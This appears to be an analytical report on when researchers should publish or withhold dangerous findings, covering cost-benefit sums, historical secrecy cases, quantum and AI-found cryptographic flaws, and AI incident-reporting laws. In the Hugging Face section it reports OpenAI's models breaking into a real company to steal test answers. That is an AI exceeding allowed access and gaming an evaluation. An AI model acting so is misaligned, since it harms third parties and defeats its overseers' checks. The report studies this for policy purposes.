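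*‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note by the research centre CSET on a TIME article, reports that leading companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models because of concerns about cybersecurity and biology. These restrictions also lower the risk of publishing findings about what a model can do, because would-be attackers can do less with that information when hardly anyone outside the company can use the model.

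### A simple calculation

These considerations fit into a short sum with five quantities. The values are invented for illustration, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that protective action follows a private report | 0.1 |
| b | Chance that protective action follows publication | 0.4 |
| B | Harm that the protective action prevents | 100 |
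| m | Added chance of misuse from publishing | 0.05 or 0.08 |
| H | Harm from misuse | 400 |

A private report is worth aB on average, which is the harm prevented multiplied by the chance that anyone prevents it. Publication is worth bB, minus the expected harm from misuse, mH. Publishing is therefore better when:

(b − a)B > mH

The left side is the extra protection that publicity brings. With the values in the table, it comes to (0.4 − 0.1) × 100 = 30. If publishing adds a 5% chance of misuse, the right side is 0.05 × 400 = 20, and the finder should publish. At 8% it is 32, and the finder should report privately. The two sides are equal at 7.5%. Nobody can estimate the chance that a stranger will misuse a paper to within three percentage points, so the finder can't rely on a result this close.

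The sum is still useful because it shows what to argue about. Debates over publication often concentrate on m and H, the danger of misuse, but the answer also depends on a, the chance that officials act when someone tells them in confidence. The likelier they are to act, the less publicity adds, and the smaller the risk of misuse that it can justify:

| Chance that officials act on a private report (a) | Extra protection from publishing | Added chance of misuse at which publishing stops being better |
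|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35 | 8.75% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

With a 5% chance of misuse, publishing is better than telling officials privately if they act on one private report in ten, but the two are equally good if they act on one in five. If officials act on only one in twenty, publishing is better even with an 8% chance of misuse. So two researchers who agree about the danger may disagree about publishing because one trusts the government more to act. How often officials act matters particularly for non-urgent threats, which they have many reasons to postpone. A government that wants researchers to keep quiet should therefore act on what they tell it privately.

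Severity matters less than one might expect, because the disaster that a warning might help someone cause is often the same one it might help prevent. In that case, B and H grow together. In the example, B is a quarter of H, as though protective action removed a 25% chance of the same disaster. If both were a thousand times larger, the break-even point would still be 7.5%. The decision depends more on how likely the disaster is if everyone stays quiet, compared with how much likelier publication makes it. That depends partly on whether somebody else is about to make the same discovery.

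This test favours publishing the mirror-life warning, since b was probably much higher than a, and m was close to zero in the near term. It weighs against publishing the exact wording that defeats an AI model's refusals. The private recipient in that case is a company, but the sum works the same way. A company that can fix the fault has good reason to do so once it knows, so publishing the wording would add very little protection and a lot of misuse. The VX article is harder to score, because the many briefings that followed it count towards b only if somebody then did something protective.

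A finder can also change the values, for example by leaving out the method. Suppose this cuts m from 8% to 2% but makes the warning slightly less convincing, so b falls from 0.4 to 0.35. The extra protection is then 25 and the expected harm from misuse is 8, so publishing is clearly better.

### What the sum leaves out

This calculation assumes that the finding is true. Suppose it has only an even chance of being true, and that acting on a false alarm would waste 20 units. The expected harm prevented by publishing then halves from 30 to 15, and the expected harm from misuse halves from 20 to 10. Publicity also makes the waste more likely, which takes another 3 units off the benefit and leaves 12 against 10.

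Publishing can also expose mistakes, a benefit the sum leaves out. The supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin remained alarming until other laboratories received the organism and could test it. AI safety research probably gets less of this benefit than it should. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone will check a finding just because it is public.

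A private report can also do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. He published nothing, but when war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

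Officials can also leak what they are told privately. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts abroad. Sharing detailed test methods would let more institutes run the tests, but a leak could help malicious people draw out the capabilities that the tests look for. A finder should therefore count in m only the misuse that publishing would risk beyond what a private report already does.

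The finder is not a neutral judge of these numbers. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom award tenure for work that scientists withhold. A company, by contrast, has an incentive to withhold embarrassing findings. Bostrom adds that scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of many insiders' power. A second opinion is therefore worthwhile whether a scientist says publication is safe or an official says it is dangerous.

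Effects on public trust are harder to quantify. People who learn that a company or a ministry withheld a warning may not believe its next reassurance. Researchers who see colleagues withhold results may find it easier to withhold their own. Bostrom calls this kind of damage to norms of seeking and reporting the truth a norm hazard, and thinks it may be the strongest reason for refusing to make any exceptions to openness. Weighing one decision at a time can miss this damage, because a single decision to keep quiet does little harm to these norms but a habit of it could do a lot.

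It also omits the option of reporting first and publishing later if nothing happens, usually after an agreed period of silence called an embargo. In the case with an 8% chance of misuse, the private report is worth 10 and immediate publication is worth 8 (40 − 32). If the finder reports first, officials act one time in ten, and the finder doesn't need to publish. The other nine times, the finder publishes, which raises the overall chance of protective action to 0.4. The expected harm from misuse falls from 32 to 28.8 because the finder publishes less often. Reporting first is then worth 40 − 28.8 = 11.2, more than either of the other choices. If officials don't act, the finder also has less reason to hope that a private report will work. The advantage of reporting first is small in this example, and would disappear if the delay made the later action a twentieth less valuable.

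### When several people hold the same finding

If several people know about a finding, any one of them can release it, so the least worried person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when nobody is selfish or reckless.

Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, and that five finders judge the question independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With twenty finders, it rises to 88%. For N finders who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

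The hydrogen bomb may be a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. Either way, its decision shows that information stays secret only if everyone who could publish it chooses not to.

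The problem resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the object is worth, so sensible bidders bid less. A finder can make a similar adjustment by imagining being the only one in the group who wants to publish. If one finder's estimate is 30 to 20 in favor of publishing, but four equally careful people with similar evidence have decided against it, the most likely explanation is that this finder has underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for errors that follow a bell curve. In a group of two, each person should act only if the estimated net benefit is at least about half the size of a typical error, and in a group of four, only if it is at least the full size.

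Bostrom and colleagues admit that few people could do that calculation in practice, so they also suggest simpler rules. The finders can talk to each other, although discussing a secret may spread it. They can defer to an existing institution or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each can imagine a vote and publish only if most of the others would agree. Under these rules, people can still think the group is wrong, but they don't act alone on that belief. In 1974 American microbiologists did something similar when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February.

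In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with the problem in much of life. A researcher who spots a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch them. The curse matters most where nothing will catch the mistake. He names three such areas: unlikely catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He says future AI belongs to all three. Publishing a dangerous method also fits his description, because no later check can undo the disclosure.

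### When deference suppresses a warning

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so an imaginary vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders. They also say that the unilateralist's curse can be real even if acting alone has usually turned out well, because other pressures may have made people too timid to begin with.

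*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that those pressures persist because people conform out of loyalty to friends or fear of lawsuits and lost funding. A general rule of deference would add to these pressures, so the author wants people who favour silence to point to specific harms. That seems fair, and a finder can do it by saying who would misuse the information and how. The author accepts that some subjects, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution.

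A commenter on the post adds that many of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. This weakens the case for deferring to them, because the curse argument depends on everyone trying to serve the common good. The 41% figure also depends on the finders making their mistakes independently. Colleagues at one AI company probably have similar outlooks and may own stock in the company. If five of them agree to stay silent, that might amount to only one or two independent opinions.

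The same formula applies when any one person can block a warning. If five people must approve it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous to release, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 41%. This may be the more common problem inside a company where lawyers, security staff, press officers and managers can each say no. Majority voting makes both wrongful release and wrongful blocking less likely. If the five judge independently, the chance that three or more make the same mistake is under 1%.

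Navaie proposes a review committee for withholding AI safety research. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study and at least one outside expert. They would write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious misuse would be, whether redaction would help, how much to withhold and when to review the decision. A public log would name the members and list the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the members hearing the challenge would be new. Navaie worries that without such a procedure, researchers could use the danger of information as an excuse to hide whatever they liked. Attackers can learn from the log that there is something worth looking for, but a vague entry reveals much less than the finding would.

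Setting up a committee takes time, and the two researchers have nine days until their deadline. They could at least show their reasoning, but not the wording itself, to a few people who don't work together and have nothing to gain from the paper.

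## How long does a withheld finding stay secret?

If the two researchers leave the exact wording out of their paper, someone else may still discover it, or one of the people they consulted may pass it on. Withholding a finding protects people only until someone rediscovers or leaks it, and only if someone uses that time to prepare.

Around 1990, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin devised an attack on the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. He shared his paper privately with trusted colleagues and CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, instead of publishing it. Attackers eventually used the technique anyway, and he never found out whether somebody had leaked the paper, stolen it or had the same idea. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), he concludes that the real effect of the delay was to hinder countermeasures, and that he was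 wrong to hold the paper back.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

The best-known attempt to keep a scientific finding secret began with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. From 1933 he wondered whether a chain reaction could release the energy inside atoms, and he feared that it would lead to enormously powerful bombs. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history drawn from letters and interviews, he expected people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had patented it.

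In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that German chemists had split uranium. If each splitting nucleus released neutrons that could split others, a chain reaction might be possible after all. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to warn him about bombs and say that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

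The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing by the middle of that month. Weart found that Columbia was the only other group then doing a similar experiment, although Joliot's team believed scientists everywhere were working on the question. Even with just two laboratories looking, if only one had withheld the finding, it would have stayed secret for a few weeks at most.

A more important number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority vote, and the Columbia group asked its journal to delay printing. On March 31 Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts with each other.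 Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot refused to join the agreement. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributes this to one letter that an American journal had published before everyone joined. Weart, who had the recollections of Joliot's colleagues, gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He worried that rivals would publish first and that his team would then struggle to get money for nuclear power. He could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The French had probably also read, in a mistaken news release, that an American team had already announced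 their result. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more believable.

On April 22 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both governments started research programmes. This is good evidence that Szilard's fear was justified, though the paper prompted the British programme as well as the German one.

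American physicists eventually stopped publishing, with little help from Washington. When Szilard raised the issue at a meeting of the government's uranium committee in April 1940, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. That spring Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secret lasted because the Germans made a mistake, and a better experiment in Germany would have ended it within the year.

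The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to which journals could send doubtful papers. Its members decided which to withhold, and Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates so that their authors would not lose credit. Smyth describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and "very successful in preventing publication". It also became easier to run because most of the country's physicists soon joined the war effort and had few papers to submit. Decades later, with no world war to convince cryptographers that silence was necessary, American academics set up a similar voluntary scheme for cryptography at the urging of the National Security Agency. According to Bellovin, it failed even to slow research.

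The success of Breit's committee unintentionally alerted a Soviet physicist to the secret. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Bellovin calls his inference arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision. That may overstate its role, since intelligence reports also prodded Stalin into starting a small project in late 1942 or early 1943, according to an archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet programme.

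The physicists stopped publishing on the whole subject, which kept the details secret but revealed to readers like Flyorov that there was something to hide. They could probably have withheld the carbon measurement alone without anyone noticing, because a journal still looks normal with one number missing.

Once the United States had used the atomic bomb, everyone knew that one could be built. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how it worked and publish the details, and the War Department objected, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

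### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google tried to warn people about a threat to elliptic-curve cryptography, and prove that it was real, without revealing how to carry out the attack. This cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions, a lot of web traffic and many electronic passports. A large enough quantum computer could break it. Nobody has built one, but researchers keep reducing the size it would need to be.

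In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, that could be used to steal a Bitcoin user's key. One needed at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits (the units of a quantum computer's memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the calculation takes. The other needed up to 1,450 qubits but only 70 million gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could run either circuit. With some of the work done in advance, it could steal a key in roughly nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to intercept a payment before it is recorded.

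Google's quantum team had published its earlier attacks on encryption in full. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that this time the team "engaged with the U.S. government", but they don't say what the officials advised. The team then published its estimates of the size of machine an attack would require and kept the circuits secret. Babbush and colleagues argue that defenders need the estimates, since people who think an attack requires a much bigger machine may put off replacing their cryptography. Attackers, however, would need the circuits. Software researchers usually wait only a few months before publishing a flaw, but they often wait longer when it is hard to fix, and replacing a currency's cryptography is very hard.

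Publishing the estimate without evidence would have caused problems too, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on confidence, and an unfounded claim that someone can break it might do damage even if nobody can. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of someone who secretly picks the numbers 2 and 3, runs a public program that adds them, and proves that the program's answer was 5. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

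In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit for the step of the attack that needs the most computation. A public program ran the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. The program generated those inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, which made it hard for Google to choose easy tests. The proof showed that Google had a circuit that passed these checks.

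Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of an even better circuit that didn't exist. Google's program had failed to check that the secret input was properly formed, so Trail of Bits could give it operations that it carried out but didn't count, and others that no quantum computer could perform. The fake circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted the proof. The flaws didn't affect Google's scientific claims, and Google fixed the program. But readers who could not see the circuit had been relying on Google's programmers as well as its physicists. Trail of Bits found the flaws only because Google had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it.

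The circuits stayed secret for about two months. On June 1 a French researcher released his own, with full details and code. His circuits, described in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. More than a hundred people and their AI agents then competed in public to improve on such circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 26 they had a design whose combined score for qubits and gates was more than 50% below Google's. This comparison is approximate because the contest's rules differ from Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both *ECDSA.Fail* and Google's paper.

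This didn't surprise Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement at Google. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he says he had wanted to publish the improvement, met objections, and accepted the proof as a compromise that he didn't expect "to survive the year". Four months earlier, his team had published the key idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney writes that "to keep one secret, you have to keep another." Anyone who read both papers could connect them, and Schrottenloher did.

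He gives other reasons to expect such secrets to be short-lived. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention, which in a field this small could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred, all now sure a solution exists. Criminals and spies would also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

Aaronson writes in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (2026) that he doubted from the start that the secret would last. The decision reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and didn't publish the result. The cryptographers he most respects rejected the comparison. They told him that decades of experience had taught them to publish, and that perhaps people who still used vulnerable systems needed to be frightened.

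Gidney's case for openness is strong, mainly because of the timescales. The circuits are useless without a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet, so hiding them could prevent a theft only if they stayed hidden until someone built one. Google aims to replace its vulnerable cryptography by 2029. Two months of secrecy made almost no difference to either date. For an ordinary software flaw, two months might have been plenty, since Trail of Bits describes the usual practice as publishing the details 30 days after a fix becomes available. A finder therefore needs to compare how long the secret is likely to last with how long the repair will take.

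### Two AI models and one signature scheme

Google's announcement may have helped others by telling them what to look for. But Anthropic kept its finding on HAWK quiet, and another researcher still produced an attack at almost the same time. HAWK is a proposed method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way in about 60 hours to weaken HAWK substantially, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Nobody used HAWK to protect real systems, and an attack at the sizes intended for use would still have been impractical.

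Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published on July 28. An anonymous preprint dated July 17 had already described a different attack on HAWK. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Hengyi Luo later claimed the preprint on NIST's public forum and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal guidance. That attack is weaker than Anthropic's and uses a different mathematical approach, so it is unlikely to have come from a leak.

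The coincidence is less surprising because NIST had publicly asked researchers to look harder at one of HAWK's mathematical assumptions, so many people with capable AI models had the same invitation at the same time. In other fields, there may be no public request directing researchers toward a dangerous finding, so it might take longer to rediscover.

Checking a result can also use up much of the head start that secrecy provides. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm by running it. But Anthropic's model also found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and that attack was much harder to check. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. Meanwhile, anyone else with a similar model could have found it too.

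In its July post, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if an AI model found a flaw in cryptography that people rely on, and suggested that academia, government and industry work out an answer together. Little more than four months later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had both found such weaknesses.

### How quickly others catch up

The same two companies had already made another discovery separately. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely held assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own and says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the central idea on October 16. If either company had kept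 the result secret, the other could have published it within days or weeks. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the result becoming public, according to Fortnow (2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

Few organisations have models as capable as those. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best public models in cybersecurity. If the gap stays the same, a downloaded model may be able to find a security flaw in about half a year that only the best public models can find today. A flaw found by an unreleased model might stay hidden longer, because the public models have to catch up first. These timings are rough, because Epoch AI measured how capable the models are, and a capable model finds a particular flaw only if someone sets it to work in the right place.

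The number of people looking matters at least as much. Suppose that each group working on a problem has a 2% chance of finding the answer in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives is then 0.98ᵏᵗ, where k is the number of groups and t is the number of months. The 2% is invented, but the pattern is general:

| Groups searching | Chance the secret lasts 2 months | Chance it lasts 12 months |
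|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 78% |
| 5 | 82% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 9% |
| 50 | 13% | under 0.1% |

A finder who needs a year to arrange a repair can reasonably hope the secret will last that long if only one other group is searching, but should expect it not to if ten are. An announcement like Google's can move a secret several rows down the table. So can a cheap AI model, because it lets people search who couldn't before. The figure should probably also be higher than 2% for a finding made by an AI model, since anyone with access to the same model has a tool that can make it.

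A private report also has a deadline, because it helps only if officials act before attackers rediscover the finding. When a non-urgent threat takes years to fix, six months of secrecy gives officials very little time.

### The secrets nobody hears about

Secrecy may work more often than these cases suggest, because people write about a secret when someone breaks it, rediscovers it or decides to reveal it. If a company found a dangerous flaw in 2020, told the right people and has said nothing since, outsiders can't count that as a success. British intelligence secretly invented public-key cryptography before academic researchers did, and outsiders learned of this only because the agency eventually disclosed it. The withheld carbon measurement is on record because the war ended and the physicists were free to talk.

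A finding can also stop being secret without the public knowing, because a criminal or foreign intelligence agency that rediscovers it has good reason to keep quiet. Google's circuits stayed out of public view for two months, so they were secret for at most that long. Someone else may have worked them out in April and told nobody.

So we can't tell from the known cases how often secrecy succeeds, or even whether they make secrecy look less reliable than it is. But they show that a secret can get out within weeks, even when its owners are careful and few people know it. It is therefore risky to rely on a finding to stay secret for long, particularly if it was made with a widely available AI model.

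Better evidence would require a list of withheld findings drawn up before anyone knew which would stay secret. Companies could make such a list using a method from Google's paper, which included a digital fingerprint of each hidden circuit. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the circuit, but if Google ever publishes the circuits, anyone can confirm that they are the ones it had in March 2026. Companies could deposit a fingerprint of everything they withhold, then reveal the findings years later and check how many of them other people had made in the meantime.

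## Through what channels can a finding reach officials, and who must report?

Keeping a finding secret gives officials time to act only if someone tells them about it, and the law mostly leaves that choice to the finder. Developers of the most powerful AI models must report some incidents to a government office, but generally only after serious harm. Some of their employees have legal protection if they report a danger. Outside evaluators and independent researchers have no duty to tell anyone, and their contracts may forbid it.

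### What the law requires of developers

Three American states have passed very similar laws on "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027.

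All three laws oblige a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same way. It means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

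A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

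The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Companies can comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign the Code promise a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The Commission says that reporting an incident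 is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
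| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
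| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Same | Same | Officials must protect confidential information |

California, New York and Illinois require all frontier developers to report incidents, but they can fine only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York and Illinois.

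None of these laws treats a dangerous capability as an incident in itself. If a developer repeated the two researchers' trial and found that its model was very good at coaching beginners in dangerous laboratory work, it would have no incident to report, because nobody would yet have been hurt. Officials might still learn of the result, but more slowly. In California, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, with redactions if necessary. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, normally every three months. A Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the office, but in New York the responsible office there must agree to the change.

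States differ in what the office can then do with a summary. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but their sharing provisions don't mention the summaries about in-house use. New York's provision covers both. The difference matters because a finding about a dangerous capability would probably appear in the summaries, and a state emergency office is unlikely to have its own specialists in biological weapons.

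### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report this, though the state laws might seem to require it.

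Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out every category except deception, so the developer has to report the incident only if it meets all three elements of that category.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. This looks deceptive, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts don't show whether the models tried to hide their actions, and an AI agent's intent is hard to establish.

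**Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this element. The breach happened during a test meant to bring out hacking skills, but as far as they know, OpenAI had designed the test for a specific task in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. An AI agent that can hack by itself could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in AI increase the possible damage. They think an incident with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties the law describes.

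The argument for reporting seems somewhat stronger on this last point than they allow. The legal definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident appears to have involved both. The law also requires only that the incident demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, not that it come close to causing one. But the developer is the first to judge whether the law applies. A company that would rather not report needs only a credible argument that one of the three elements is not met, and OpenAI had such an argument for all three.

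Officials might not have learned much from a report anyway. California's form covers the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved in-house use of the model. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen warning signs. OpenAI voluntarily published a summary, but many such questions were still unanswered when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

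The European rules fit the incident better because the Code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that doesn't depend on deaths or deception. But one of the two models was unreleased, so it's less certain that the reporting duty applied. The Commission's power to enforce these rules was also not due to begin until August 2, about two weeks after the breach became public.

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of a risk, even if nobody has been harmed. This could include unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They think a wide duty is reasonable if the first report is short and the full account can wait until the company has dealt with the problem. Their most persuasive point is that current laws get the order wrong, because a developer often can't tell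 whether a model deceived it, or whether risk has increased, without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. New York's office will have the power to consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements for more information after an incident, so it may be able to fix part of this problem without a new law.

### What developers promise

Before these state laws existed, leading developers had promised to keep governments informed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes commitments to report AI systems' capabilities and limitations to the US government and to give UK officials early or priority access to models. Some companies' safety policies contain similar promises, though a company may let itself decide what to share.

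California may have made such promises partly enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't follow it. A company whose framework promises to notify the government within two days of finding a dangerous capability could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise. But the law doesn't require the framework to include such a promise, so a company can easily avoid this risk by promising something vaguer, or nothing.

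Companies have several reasons to report as little as possible. Kolt and colleagues point out that a report could expose commercial secrets to competitors, damage the company's reputation, or help someone sue it. A company that reports when its rivals don't may also look more dangerous than they do, even if it has only tested its models more carefully. A strict duty to disclose test results could also give developers a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the tests as well, so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less.

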